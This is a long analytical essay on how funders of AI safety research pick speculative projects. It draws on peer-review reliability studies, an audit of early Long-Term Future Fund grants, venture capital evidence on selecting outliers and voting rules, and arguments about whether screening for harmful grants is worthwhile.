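Reviewers may agree least about the proposals most likely to be funded. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* reports that pairs of reviewers would have put 81% to 82% of the poorer applications on the same side of a hypothetical funding line, but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Some of this gap arose because the band of fundable scores was narrow, so a small difference in score could move a proposal across the line.

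Some programmes report much better agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of European research fellowships, found that reviewers' independent scores were generally very close. But most of those proposals received high marks, and reviewers who give nearly everything a high mark will agree without identifying the best proposals. In the Norwegian data, for example, the funder Foundation Dam had the smallest disagreements between reviewers but also the lowest reliability, because its applications all received similar scores.

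### Novel and risky proposals

Adding reviewers can average out random error, but not a bias they share. Azoulay and Li cite work by Boudreau and colleagues (2016) as evidence that peer review sometimes filters out the most novel or creative proposals. If reviewers of AI safety proposals share this tendency, a fund could get highly reliable scores and still reject the same unusual proposals every time.

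Averaging reviewers' scores may add to the problem, because an original proposal often annoys at least one reviewer. A proposal with scores of 7, 7 and 2 averages 5.3, so it ranks below one with scores of 6, 6 and 5, which averages 5.7. Azoulay and Li suggest looking closely at proposals that divide reviewers, since disagreement might be a sign of originality. Disagreement is probably a weak sign, though, because reviewers also disagree a lot about ordinary proposals.

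Reviewers may also discourage risk by demanding results at renewal. Azoulay and Li describe a 2011 comparison between researchers funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American foundation, and similar NIH grantees. The institute funds researchers for five years and is lenient at the first renewal, whereas the NIH expects results. The institute's researchers produced very highly cited papers at a higher rate, and also more papers that hardly anyone cited, as one would expect if they took more risks. The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of lenient renewal from that of selection, because the institute may have chosen people who were already bolder.

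### What became of early AI safety grants

The evidence from AI safety is much thinner. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) examined grants that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made in November 2018 and April 2019. The fund's managers chose the 21 April grantees through independent votes and discussion (LTFF, *April 2019*, 2019), and commenters harshly criticized some of the choices.

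Sempere judged 23 grants, mostly alone and from a quick search of public information, after the grantees had at least two years to produce something. He left out five others because of possible conflicts of interest. He rated each project by how it had turned out compared with what one might have expected at the start.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
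| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere called this a success rate of 30% to 40%. He found it disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The rate in his table is higher, with 11 of the 23 grants (48%) meeting or exceeding expectations. Those grants received 41% of the money. If all six grants with little information also succeeded, the rate would be 74%. Some may have, because Sempere found unpublished or hard-to-find work when he followed up on a few grantees.

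Two of Sempere's examples show how loose the measure was. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI safety, and their average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, though he admitted that nobody knew whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors. A community centre in Moscow received $50,000 and survived, and he rated that grant as successful as expected, based largely on the organiser's account.

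These results do not show whether the fund's managers could recognise outliers. A project can meet expectations without producing a breakthrough, some of the grants did not pay for research, and Sempere did not examine the applicants the fund had rejected. The sample of 23 grants is also too small to reliably distinguish skill from luck. Sempere kept most of his verdicts private to spare people whose risky projects had failed, so outsiders can't check them.

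The Long-Term Future Fund published nine fictionalised proposals. Every summary lists the applicants' past achievements, and six mention published work, so a respectable record was evidently not enough to decide a case near the funding bar. The fund did not say which proposals it had accepted. One reader complained about this, with some justification, because people who disagreed with the fund could not tell where they would have chosen differently.

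During a public dispute over a past $100,000 grant, one of the LTFF's managers replied that donors should not expect the rigour of GiveWell, whose average grant exceeded $5 million, compared with about $40,000 at the LTFF. The fund saw its grants as seed money for long shots that larger funders could take up later. If both organisations spent 2% of each grant on checking it, GiveWell would have $100,000 per grant and the LTFF would have $800. The dispute is weak evidence about the quality of the fund's other choices, since any fund that backs long shots will make some grants that look foolish afterwards.

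### Track record, references and familiar names

Since reviewers can't reliably judge a speculative idea, they rely on what they know about the applicant. Past work seems to be useful evidence, since grantees in Sempere's review who had already done the kind of work they proposed were significantly more successful. A track record also shows that someone can finish a project without much supervision. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) reports that John Wentworth, an independent researcher with a long list of influential work, asked for $35,000 to test a theory about how AI systems represent the world. Four of the five managers who scored his application gave it the highest possible mark.

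An applicant's track record is harder to judge when they change fields. Adam Gleave, then one of the fund's managers, assessed a request for $60,000 from Adam Shimi, who had a doctorate in distributed computing, the study of how separate computers work together. Shimi's earlier papers had only six citations, and Gleave did not know the field well enough to judge them. He relied mainly on Shimi's recent writing about AI safety, and also on the reputation of the conferences that had accepted the earlier papers.

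Sempere noticed that successful grantees had often worked on a project unpaid before a funder supported them. A fund that expects this will miss people who can't afford to work unpaid, and probably also company researchers whose best work is confidential. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example have a track record, and that 6 of the 10 outliers are among them. If the good reviewer reads only those 300 proposals, about 5 outliers and 29 ordinary projects receive grants. That is about three fewer outliers than if the reviewer had read all 1,000 proposals, even though the fund looks nearly twice as accurate because the share of grants that go to outliers rises from 7.5% to 14%. If each outlier is worth $10 million, the loss far exceeds the money saved on ordinary projects.

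References can show what a list of papers can't, such as whether the applicant did a fair share of joint work or tends to abandon projects. Evan Hubinger, an established safety researcher, was spending about an hour a week mentoring Shimi, which reassured Gleave. Hubinger was also a guest manager at the fund but did not vote on this grant.

The people who know an applicant's work best often have a stake in it. Azoulay and Li describe this problem at the NIH, where Li found in 2017 that reviewers favoured applicants from their own fields but were also substantially better informed about them. Azoulay and Li advise funders to weigh the bias against the knowledge instead of excluding every reviewer with a conflict of interest. AI safety has so few experienced grantmakers that a reviewer may well know an applicant's referee personally, and will probably trust a friend's praise more than a stranger's.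 This disadvantages applicants whose referees the reviewer doesn't know. It may also disadvantage applicants who criticise the leading researchers, because they could struggle to find a well-known referee.

Reviewers can take a familiar university or employer as evidence that another selective institution has already vetted the applicant. Gleave was wary of funding doctorates because the best students could usually find money elsewhere, leaving the LTFF with applicants other funders had rejected. He made an exception for Amon Elders, who received $250,000. Elders was ineligible for most other funding and had five doctoral offers, including from Oxford and Cambridge. When considering a grant to a new laboratory at Cambridge, Gleave wrote that he would expect doctoral applicants to be much weaker outside the top 20 or so universities.

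A fund that relies on admissions committees saves time but repeats their mistakes. It will tend to overlook self-taught researchers, people who changed careers late and people from countries without a famous university. Committees also choose students for how likely they seem to complete a degree, which is different from having an idea that most experts would reject.

Reviewers can easily count the same advantage several times. A place in a leading laboratory often brings publications and well-known referees, so the three are not independent signs of ability. A reviewer who treats them as independent will overrate people from those laboratories and mark an outsider down three times for not having had a place in one.

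## What venture investing shows about picking outliers

Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies, most of which fail, and hope that a few will grow enough to pay for the rest. They face much the same problem as a funder of speculative research, but their results are easier to study. When a startup is sold or goes public, its investors learn in dollars how good their choice was.

### How few investments pay

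*Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) examines American startups that received their first early-stage venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% lost money for their investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, but these produced about half of the total gross return. The average company in that 6% therefore returned about 16 times as many dollars as the average company outside it. The paper also cites figures from eleven early-stage investment firms, where 64% of investments lost money and 8% produced about 60% of the return.

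Some of these returns are estimates, because buyers often don't disclose what they paid and failing companies can linger for years. Kerr and colleagues assumed that undisclosed sales brought in 1.5 times the amount invested, and that companies which had raised nothing for three years were worth a quarter of the amount invested. Other assumptions gave similar results.

The best investments can also look poor at the start. Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins each put $12.5 million into Google in 1999, and Sequoia's stake had returned 320 times its cost by the time the firm sold it in 2005. David Cowan of Bessemer Ventures had reportedly declined even to meet the founders, who were renting space in his friend's garage. Bessemer now publishes an "anti-portfolio" of successful companies it turned down. A grant fund could keep a similar list, but it would miss many good ideas. They are harder to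 notice than successful companies because a rejected theorist may take another job and leave the idea untested.

Research results are probably skewed too, though nobody has measured the value of AI safety projects well enough to compare them with startups. Half of the venture return came from outside the top 6%, so it was less concentrated than the usual talk about outliers suggests. But these figures cover only the kind of company that venture investors like. According to Kerr and colleagues, investors prefer fields such as software, where they can test an idea cheaply and sell the company within a few years, and they largely gave up on renewable energy production after losing money on biofuels and solar power. It may take decades to learn whether a theory of how to align superintelligence works, so the returns on such research could be far more skewed.

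### Where investors find deals

In *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019) surveyed 885 investors at 681 firms. The average firm looks at about 200 companies a year and invests in four. For each investment, it considers about 100 companies, meets the managers of 28, discusses 10 among its partners, investigates about 5 in depth and makes a formal offer to 1.7.

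Only 10% of the investments began with an unsolicited approach from the company. 31% came through the investors' professional networks, 28% from their own searches, 20% from other investors and 8% from companies they had already funded. Investors reported working 55 hours a week, including 22 spent networking and looking for deals.

The 10% figure counts the investments firms made, not the approaches they received, so it does not show that unsolicited proposals are bad. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) comes closer to answering that question, using the records of a Chicago fund that considered 8,815 deals between 2015 and 2021. The fund closely analysed 2.7% of the companies it had found itself, mostly through events and training programmes for startups. It closely analysed 5.3% of those that approached it or came through its acquaintances, and 13.5% of those that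 another investor had proposed funding jointly. Half of the companies from other investors went on to raise more than $1 million, a significantly higher share than in the other two groups.

A referral from an investor who is putting in money therefore seems to be a good sign, unlike a refusal. Grantmakers can use the same distinction. A funder that offers to pay half of a project's budget is backing its opinion with its own money, although it may also want someone to share the cost.

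Grantmakers can also search actively for projects, and Coefficient Giving already finds most of its projects this way. But searching through contacts mostly turns up people the contacts know. It also may not give a funder an advantage, since Gompers and colleagues found that more and less successful venture firms got their deals through much the same routes, though the quality of their contacts may have differed.

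Venture investors can also spend far more on checking than most grantmakers can. The average firm spends 118 hours investigating a deal and calls ten references. If a grantmaker's time costs $50 an hour, that much work would cost $5,900, about 14% of an average grant from the Long-Term Future Fund.

### When founders choose their investors

A promising startup may have several investors to choose from. Gompers and colleagues cite a 2004 study by David Hsu, who found that high-quality venture firms win deals even when they offer a lower price. For example, a founder might accept $2 million from a respected firm for 25% of the company, even though a less respected firm offered the same amount for 20%. The founder gives up an extra 5% of the company, presumably because the respected firm's name will help attract staff, customers and more money.

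Investors with weaker reputations then choose from what is left. Like the second funder in the earlier example, they can have poor results without being poor judges. A good reputation can also sustain itself, because early successes attract better founders, who produce more successes.

This makes it hard to tell how much of an investor's record comes from good judgement. Morten Sørensen's 2007 study, as summarised by Gompers and colleagues, used a model of how investors and companies pair up to attribute about 60% of the difference in returns to finding and selecting companies and about 40% to the help investors gave them afterwards. It could not separate finding good companies from choosing well among them. When Gompers and colleagues surveyed investors, 49% ranked selection as the most important of the three, 27% later help and 23% finding deals. Investors may overrate their own judgement,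 though, since the median respondent claimed that their previous fund was in the top quarter of the industry.

Success in venture investing is concentrated among a small share of investors. *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) studied more than 100,000 people at American venture firms and found that 5% of investors generated 90% of the profits. Fewer than 40% of those who had made any investments were ever credited with a successful one.

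Luck alone would produce a good deal of concentration. If 1,000 equally skilled investors each made ten investments, and each investment had a 1% chance of becoming a giant company, only about 96 investors would own a giant, and they would look more skilled than the rest. Jackson and Strebulaev found that education and work experience predict investors' results, which they consider a sign of lasting skill, but the same backgrounds might also give investors better access to founders.

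The leftover problem should affect a less well-known grantmaker less than a less well-known investor. Founders give up part of their company to each investor, so they have to limit how many they accept. A researcher gives up nothing comparable and can take money from several funders, as Timaeus did when four regrantors supported it. The problem returns once a large funder pays a project's whole budget.

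Grantmakers also have no record of profits to show which of them choose well. Researchers probably judge them by their budget size, speed and past grantees. A large funder could therefore attract the best applicants for years even if its judgement were ordinary.

### Can investors pick winners early?

Kerr and colleagues obtained private data from a successful venture firm that had invested more than $1 billion. Its partners had scored each company when they first invested. The correlation between these scores and eventual returns was only 0.1, and companies that did extremely well had received about the same scores as those that failed. Among angel investors, the correlation was below 0.1.

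These figures leave out the companies that the investors refused, so they understate how well the investors could judge companies. If a firm invests only in the 1% of companies it rates highest, the scores of those companies will be close together. Even if scores and results both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.3 across all applicants, the correlation among the top 1% will be only about 0.1, so investors who could reject weak companies fairly well would still appear to be almost guessing.

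Jang and Kaplan avoided this problem because the Chicago fund kept records of companies it had turned down. The fund scored 366 companies on their team, market, product and prospects for a later sale or funding round, then invested in 114. The table shows outcomes as of March 2024 for the companies in the Midwest, the fund's home region. A company counts as failed if nobody had bought it and it had raised no money since 2020.

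| Fund's decision | Raised at least $1 million | Raised at least $10 million | Raised at least $25 million | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused without close analysis | 24% | 7% | 3% | 56% |
| Refused after close analysis | 61% | 15% | 5% | 32% |
| Invested | 88% | 32% | 13% | 26% |

The fund selected better companies at both stages. If it had chosen at random, about 8% of its investments would have raised $10 million, instead of 32%. But it looked closely at so few companies that most of the successes were among those it turned down. It rejected about 5,000 Midwestern companies at the first stage, and 7% of them, or roughly 350, raised $10 million, compared with about 36 of its investments.

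The fund's own help might explain part of the difference, but Jang and Kaplan think selection is the more likely cause. The fund's first investments averaged only $110,000, and it did not try to improve how the companies ran. Many of the companies it rejected after close analysis also found other venture investors, so they had access to similar help.

Raising money is an imperfect measure of success. One company in the fund's portfolio raised less than $1 million, which counts as a failure in every column of the table that measures fundraising, but it then sold for almost 70 times what the fund had invested. It was the best of the 63 investments that had raised less than $10 million. By December 2022, those investments were worth 2.5 times their cost on average, but without that sale the average would have been about 1.4.

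AI safety funders have the same difficulty, as Manifund's valuation of its Timaeus grants showed. Venture investors can eventually check their judgement against a sale, but safety funders rarely have an equivalent test. They could at least make the same comparison of accepted and refused applicants, using expert assessments of the applicants' later research instead of the money they raised.

Rejected founders also have more possible funders than rejected safety researchers do. Across all regions, 30% of the companies that the Chicago fund refused without close analysis later raised at least $1 million. The United States had 462 active venture firms in 2010, according to Kerr and colleagues, whereas Manifund's estimates of AI safety funding cover 13 funders. A mistaken refusal is therefore probably more likely to end a safety project than a startup.

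### People or ideas

Venture investors, like grantmakers, pay close attention to the applicant. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, 47% of firms named the management team as the most important factor in choosing an investment, and 37% named something about the business, such as its product or market. Firms emphasized people more at the earliest stages, when there is little else to assess.

The Chicago fund's scores suggest that this emphasis on founders may be partly mistaken. A high team score predicted that a company would raise its first $1 million, but not that it would raise $10 million or more. A high product score predicted that a company would raise at least $10 million and at least $25 million, and that it would be less likely to fail. Jang and Kaplan note that two other studies, using machine learning on American and French companies, also concluded that investors give too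 much weight to founders.

If grants follow the same pattern, applicants' track records will predict who wins the next grant better than they predict who makes a discovery. But the venture result is too weak to justify ignoring track records, because it comes from one small fund and the estimates are noisy. The fund's product score also reflected how customers had responded, which was early evidence that the idea worked, and a theorist's new proposal has no comparable evidence behind it.

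Judging people also invites favouritism. *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?* (Fitzgerald and Ray, 2025) analysed more than 18,500 scores that a venture firm's staff gave to over 7,000 applicants to its accelerator, a programme that invests in startups and trains their founders. When staff first scored the written applications alone, those who shared a founder's sex, ethnicity or university gave scores 8% to 11% higher than colleagues reading the same application. The gap was largest for companies without revenue and for first-time founders, where there were few facts to rely on, and speculative research proposals offer even fewer.

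The gap disappeared after staff interviewed the founders together and discussed them before giving new scores. In the NIH experiment, by contrast, discussion left different panels as far apart as before. Fitzgerald and Ray also report that the companies chosen after the group interviews did better than those that would have won on the written scores. They credit the groups, but only the chosen companies received the accelerator's money and training. The interviews also gave staff new information. The evidence that discussion removes favouritism is stronger than the evidence that it picks better companies. A safety fund could test the effect on favouritism cheaply by having two reviewers score each proposal before and after talking.

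### One champion or a consensus

Venture firms often let one enthusiastic partner overrule doubtful colleagues. *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 35 of the largest American venture firms, whose investment committees averaged about ten partners. For seed investments, the earliest stage, 60% of the firms let a single partner go ahead whatever the others thought, and another 30% did so unless somebody vetoed the deal. The share that let a single partner decide fell to 20% at the next stage, and most firms required a majority or consensus for mature companies. *Catching outliers*, a later version of the study, reports that the firms' stated reason for letting one partner decide was to "catch outliers".

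Their model explains why this might work. Each partner sees a different aspect of a company, and the company's value is the sum of these aspects. Suppose five partners each vote yes if the aspect they understand is worth at least 5 points. One company is worth 6 points on every aspect, for a total of 30. Another is worth 40 on its technology and 1 on each of the other four, for a total of 44. The first company gets five votes and the second gets one, so a majority rule funds only the first, even though the second is worth more. Averaging scores on a ten-point scale would also favor the first company, because the scale caps the 40 at 10.

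The argument depends on how the aspects vary. If they have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are fairly common, a very large total usually comes from one extraordinary aspect. If they follow a bell curve, it usually comes from several good ones, and a majority will vote to invest. Malenko and colleagues think this is why firms change their voting rule as companies mature and returns become less skewed.

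They also calculated how much the rule could matter for a fund with five partners and 25 investments. The last column of the table converts their results into a success rate per investment, assuming investments succeed independently of one another.

| Approval needed | Chance that at least one investment returns ten times its cost | Implied chance for each investment |
|---|---|---|
| One partner | 55.7% | 3.2% |
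| Majority | 20.2% | 0.9% |
| All five partners | 15.0% | 0.6% |

Even with the best rule, about 97% of investments in this example fall short of a tenfold return. The numbers illustrate the model and do not come from comparing real funds.

Fitzgerald and Ray's accelerator chose companies by average score. They compared 48 companies that it accepted only because it used the average with 63 that it rejected but would have accepted if it had used each company's highest score. The accepted companies were less likely to fail and raised money more often, but there was some evidence that the rejected companies, which each had an enthusiastic supporter, included more enormous successes. Only the accepted companies received the accelerator's help, which could explain their higher survival rate. The rejected companies' big successes are more impressive because they came without that help, but with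 so few companies, one or two lucky ones could have produced the result.

Changing the voting rule can also change how people vote. *The Effect of Organizational Aggregation Structures* (2020) reports that the venture firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson decided to require only one favourable vote after missing many companies that later succeeded. The paper warns that a new threshold may not work as intended. For example, a partner who knows that one vote will commit the firm may become more cautious, which would cancel some of the benefit.

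In AI safety, regranting and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method both resemble champion voting. The case for them is strongest when reviewers know about different things. If one reviewer understands the mathematics and another understands how companies train models, either may see merit in a proposal that the other could not. A champion who has the same knowledge as the other reviewers and is simply more optimistic mostly adds noise to the evaluation.

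Malenko and colleagues add that partners must want roughly the same thing, because a champion rule also lets people push pet projects that benefit themselves. Research funders will find this condition harder to meet. Partners in a venture firm share in its profits, and repeated failures will eventually embarrass whoever championed them. A grantmaker who backs a friend or a favourite theory may never face that embarrassment, because the project was likely to produce nothing visible anyway. The rule also brings back the unilateralist's curse, which matters less to investors because they can lose only what they invested.

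Publishing each champion's name and reasons, as Manifund does, would help. A fund could also give each reviewer a fixed number of solo approvals a year. A reviewer with only two would have to save them for the projects they believed in most.

### What an equity contract reveals

Venture investors can learn from how founders negotiate in a way that grantmakers cannot. An investor who doubts a company can ask for a larger share for the same money. By itself, this risks driving away the founders with the best companies, as in Akerlof's used-car market.

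Other terms, such as the liquidation preference, cost a confident founder less. This term lets investors recover their money before anyone else is paid. Suppose an investor pays $2 million for 20% of a company. If the company sells for $3 million, the founder receives $2.4 million without the preference but only $1 million with it. If it sells for $100 million, the founder receives $80 million either way, because the investor does better by taking 20% than by recovering the $2 million. A founder therefore has good reason to resist the term if they privately expect a small sale, but almost none if they expect a huge one. Gompers and colleagues found that investors rarely give way on liquidation preferences or on vesting, which makes founders earn their shares by staying.

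Investors can also judge a company's quality by the share its founder keeps. In Hayne Leland and David Pyle's 1977 model of this idea, founders know more than investors about their projects and dislike having all their wealth in one company. Suppose a good company is worth $10 million on average and a poor one $4 million, and investors assume that a company is good if its founder keeps 80% of it. The risk of keeping that much feels as bad to the founder as losing $2 million.

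The founder of a good company who sells 20% for $2 million keeps shares worth $8 million. That totals $10 million, or $8 million after subtracting $2 million for the risk, compared with $4 million from selling the whole company to investors who think it is poor. The founder of a poor company could also sell 20% for $2 million, but the remaining shares would be worth only $3.2 million. After subtracting $2 million for the risk, this founder would have $3.2 million, less than the $4 million from selling the whole company. Investors can therefore believe that a founder who keeps a large share has a good company.

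An ordinary research grant gives the researcher no shares to keep, so the nearest equivalent is accepting a lower salary. A founder who keeps shares in a good company is repaid when they prove valuable, but a researcher who gives up $20,000 of pay never recovers it, however important the resulting theorem is. Asking for a pay cut could also drive away strong applicants who have company offers. A low salary request is evidence of commitment, and perhaps of private wealth, but only weak evidence that the idea is good.

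### Open competitions at the US Air Force

Research grants to companies fall between ordinary science funding and venture capital, because the funder takes no shares but the recipients can still attract investors and customers. Sabrina Howell and colleagues studied such grants in *Opening up Military Innovation* (2023). The US Air Force had traditionally asked small companies to develop particular technologies. It then added open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might use.

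Howell and colleagues compared companies that scored just above the cut-off for an award with those that scored just below it. These companies should be similar, so later differences between them are probably due to the award. Winning an open competition made a company more likely to raise venture capital and to have the military adopt its technology, but winning a conventional competition did neither. The open competitions attracted less established companies, but Howell and colleagues concluded that this did not fully explain why the open awards worked better.

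The result supports letting applicants suggest the topic, as the Long-Term Future Fund did, rather than having them choose from a list like Open Philanthropy's 21 research areas. It only partly applies to AI safety research, because the Air Force could buy whatever worked and private investors could judge the companies for themselves. The comparison also measures a grant's effect only on applicants near the cut-off, and an outlier might have scored far above or below it.

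A safety funder could still use the method by keeping its scores and following the applicants who narrowly missed out, but one round would include too few applicants near the cutoff. The Alignment Project chose 60 of its 101 finalists, and perhaps 20 finalists were close enough to the cutoff to compare. If half of those 20 won grants, and a grant raised the chance of a notable result from 5% to 15%, the winners would be expected to produce only one more notable result than the others. Several funders would have to combine many rounds of scores to detect even a large effect.

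## How a bad grant differs from a failed equity investment

A venture investor who backs a hopeless company can lose only the stake. In August 2023, commenting on Linch's warning about projects that other funders had refused, Austin Chen of Manifund said he thought funders of speculative work should act more like seed investors than like Harvard admitting a class. A university needs a high average because its prestige and the students' influence on one another depend on it, whereas a seed investor can accept 99 failures if the hundredth company is the next Facebook. Chen added that the impact of grants is much harder to measure than a startup's finances.

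Jeff Kaufman replied that a seed investor can lose only the money invested, while a grant can leave the world worse off than if the funder had kept the money. A grantee might do combative, unconvincing outreach, or show poor judgement about dangerous information and consult nobody. Chen, who had heard this argument many times, agreed that the danger was real but was not sure it should count for much.

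There are good arguments for Chen's view. The best projects often look unpromising at first, as he had seen from the applicant's side. Manifold, the prediction market site he helped found, looked "pretty sketchy" by his own account, and the startup programme Y Combinator rejected it before Scott Alexander gave it a grant. Extra checks discourage good applicants as well as harmful ones, and most speculative researchers have little power to do damage. If advanced AI is as dangerous as these funders believe, missing a discovery for lack of a grant could also be as harmful as an accident that a grant causes.

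Kaufman's point extends beyond occasional disasters, however, because limiting losses changes which gambles are worth taking. Suppose a project costs 1 unit and is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 10 units of harm. An investor who could collect the good and ignore the harm would expect to gain 4 units (half of 10, minus the 1-unit cost). If the project could instead do 100 units of either, the investor would expect to gain 49. A funder who counts the harm expects to lose 1 unit in both cases. Greater risk raises the investor's expected gain, but the funder can expect a gain only if the expected good outweighs the expected harm, so habits that suit venture capital may not suit philanthropy.

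Rare harm is also hard to learn from. If 3% of grants do serious damage, a fund that makes 23 grants has about a 50% chance of making no harmful ones. In that case, it could easily conclude that its checks were a waste of time.

### Chen's two portfolios

Chen argued that how carefully a funder should filter projects depends on how the good and bad outcomes are distributed, and he illustrated this with two portfolios of 100 projects. In the first, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each, and the other 95 are worth about nothing. In the second, two projects are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each. He thought funding freely would do well in the first case and careful filtering would matter a lot in the second.

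Suppose a funder adds a screen that keeps half of the successes and a quarter of the harmful projects. The totals in the last column are averages, so they need not be whole numbers.

| Portfolio | Good done | Harm done | Total without the screen | Total with the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 400 | +600 | +400 |
| Second | 2,000 | 3,000 | −1,000 | +250 |

The same screen does damage in the first portfolio and rescues the second. In general, let *G* be the good that a portfolio would do without a screen and *H* the harm. A screen that costs *k* loses a share *m* of the good and removes a share *r* of the harm. The total changes from

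*G* − *H*

to

(1 − *m*)*G* − (1 − *r*)*H* − *k*

Leaving aside the grant money saved, the screen therefore pays if

*rH* > *mG* + *k*

Screening is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents exceeds the benefit it loses plus the cost of running it. In the first portfolio, the screen prevents 300 units of harm but loses 500 units of benefit. In the second, it prevents 2,250 units of harm and loses 1,000 units of benefit, so it would be worthwhile even if it cost 1,200 units to run.

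Screening can make sense even when a portfolio does more good than harm. If this screen were free, it would increase the portfolio's net good whenever the harm exceeded two-thirds of the good. A funder whose grants did 1,000 units of good and 800 of harm would raise its net total from 200 to 300 by using it. If the harm before screening were more than twice the good, even the screened grants would do net harm, and the funder should make no grants.

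Funders seldom know which kind of portfolio they have. With Chen's numbers, a free screen gains 1,250 units if the funder has the second portfolio and loses 200 if it has the first, so the screen is worth using if the second is at least 14% likely. This supports Kaufman's position more than Chen's own reading of the example did. But Chen invented the numbers to make a point, and the threshold would be much higher than 14% if the second portfolio's harms were smaller.

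The quality of the screen matters as well. A screen that removed three-quarters of the harm from the first portfolio could lose no more than 30% of the good and still improve it. Chen compared funding everybody with a process that tries to pick the ten best projects out of the 100. Even if that process avoided all four harmful projects, it would have to include the one success at least 60% of the time to match the 600 units from funding everybody. Reviewers who disagree as much as those in the NIH and Norwegian studies are unlikely to do that.

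Looking for danger may be easier than looking for merit. A funder could ask only whether a project might do serious harm, and fund everything else as freely as Chen would like. This screen rejects few projects that would have succeeded if the dangerous ones are easy to recognise, for instance because they involve a method for making models more capable. It rejects many if the warning signs are personal, such as a reckless manner or a patchy history, since the founders of excellent projects may show them too. Linch, for example, worried for no reason about one applicant's "yellow flags". A funder should also count the good projects lost when people don't apply because they expect an investigation.

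Chen's intuition is that the best projects do much more good than the worst ones do harm. Nobody has the data to test this. Even Sempere's review of early grants by the Long-Term Future Fund had no category for projects that did harm.

### Kinds of harm

*Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* (Wiblin and Lempel, 2018) describes six kinds of accidental harm. The article, written for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours and since updated, treats global health as relatively safe because the field is large and respected and can often measure its results. It considers AI policy and strategy perhaps the riskiest area 80,000 Hours recommends, because people dispute whether the problem is real, success is hard to measure, and much of the work involves coordinating groups with conflicting interests. By those standards, a mathematician working alone poses much less risk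 than a new organisation that speaks to governments.

A danger peculiar to AI safety is that a grant may help make AI more powerful. The most disputed example is probably the $30 million ($10 million a year for three years) that Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended for OpenAI, then a nonprofit that worked mostly on advancing AI research. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance.

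Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and relatively little from the money. It argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. Close contact would also help Open Philanthropy understand the field and meet its leading researchers. In its published summary, Open Philanthropy does not discuss whether the grant might speed up AI development, though it warns that its full reasoning would be very hard to convey.

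Years later, people still disagree about whether Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI did good or harm. Karnofsky has since said that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. However, he did not accept that OpenAI had been a harmful force, and called the question highly debatable. One defender called the grant quite likely the best Open Philanthropy ever made. A critic guessed that the harm from speeding up the race by 0.1% would outweigh the benefit of making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, but said a decent counterargument might reverse this view.

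The usual examples of harm from dangerous information are hypothetical. 80,000 Hours repeats one from Nick Bostrom, in which scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them want to keep it secret, but one mentions it at a conference. A newcomer to a field can make a subtler mistake by publicising a possible weapon so that governments will prepare for it, which also alerts people who would use it. There seems to be no public case of an AI safety grant that released dangerous information. That is only mildly reassuring, since anyone who knew of such a case would have good reason not to publicise it.

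Damage to a field's reputation is better documented, but the most prominent case involves a donor, not a grantee. Sam Bankman-Fried said he was making money to give it away, and the causes he had supported suffered after his exchange collapsed. Grants can do similar damage on a smaller scale. A founder who pitches a half-formed idea to every wealthy donor in the field may make those donors less willing to meet the next applicant. Mediocre papers can put promising students off a subject if they are the first ones the students read. A funder who worries too much about this will refuse anything odd, and 80,000 Hours warns against letting concern about reputation get in the way of good work.

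A project can also do harm by discouraging others from starting similar ones. When 80,000 Hours announced that it would research how to do the most good with a career, others in the effective altruism movement put off starting something similar. The organization has also heard from several people who decided not to start a local group because one already existed, but that group then became inactive. A project's early choices can also be hard to undo. In its first years, 80,000 Hours sought easy publicity by promoting well-paid jobs as a way to fund charities. Many people still think this is its main recommendation, although it has said several times that most people should do something else.

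Crowding out is easy to miss because the project may look successful. Suppose a researcher would do work worth 100 units in an existing group, and a grant persuades them to leave and do work worth 60 units alone. The funder sees 60 units of research and counts the grant as a success, but the field is 40 units worse off. The loss is smaller if someone equally able takes the researcher's old position, but that may not happen in a field short of experienced researchers.

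Some charities outside AI have done measurable harm. Scared Straight, an American programme that took teenagers into prisons to frighten them away from crime, appears to have made them more likely to offend. Researchers found evidence of this by comparing participants with similar teenagers who did not take part. There is only one AI safety field, so nobody can compare it with a version in which a funder refused a particular grant.

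### Whom the loss floor protects

Startups can hurt people who never invested in them by polluting, misleading customers or releasing a dangerous product. Their shareholders usually don't have to pay for damage beyond what the company owns, so other people bear the rest.

Limited liability may even increase the damage. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) studied a US Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies more protection from the cost of cleaning up after their subsidiaries. They compared affected and unaffected subsidiaries before and after the decision, and found that stronger protection led to a 5% to 9% increase in toxic emissions. The subsidiaries do not seem to have produced more goods, but the evidence suggests that they spent less on equipment to reduce pollution. Akey and Appel explain that a company whose assets can't cover all the claims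 against it has a reason to do things that are profitable for its owners but harmful to society.

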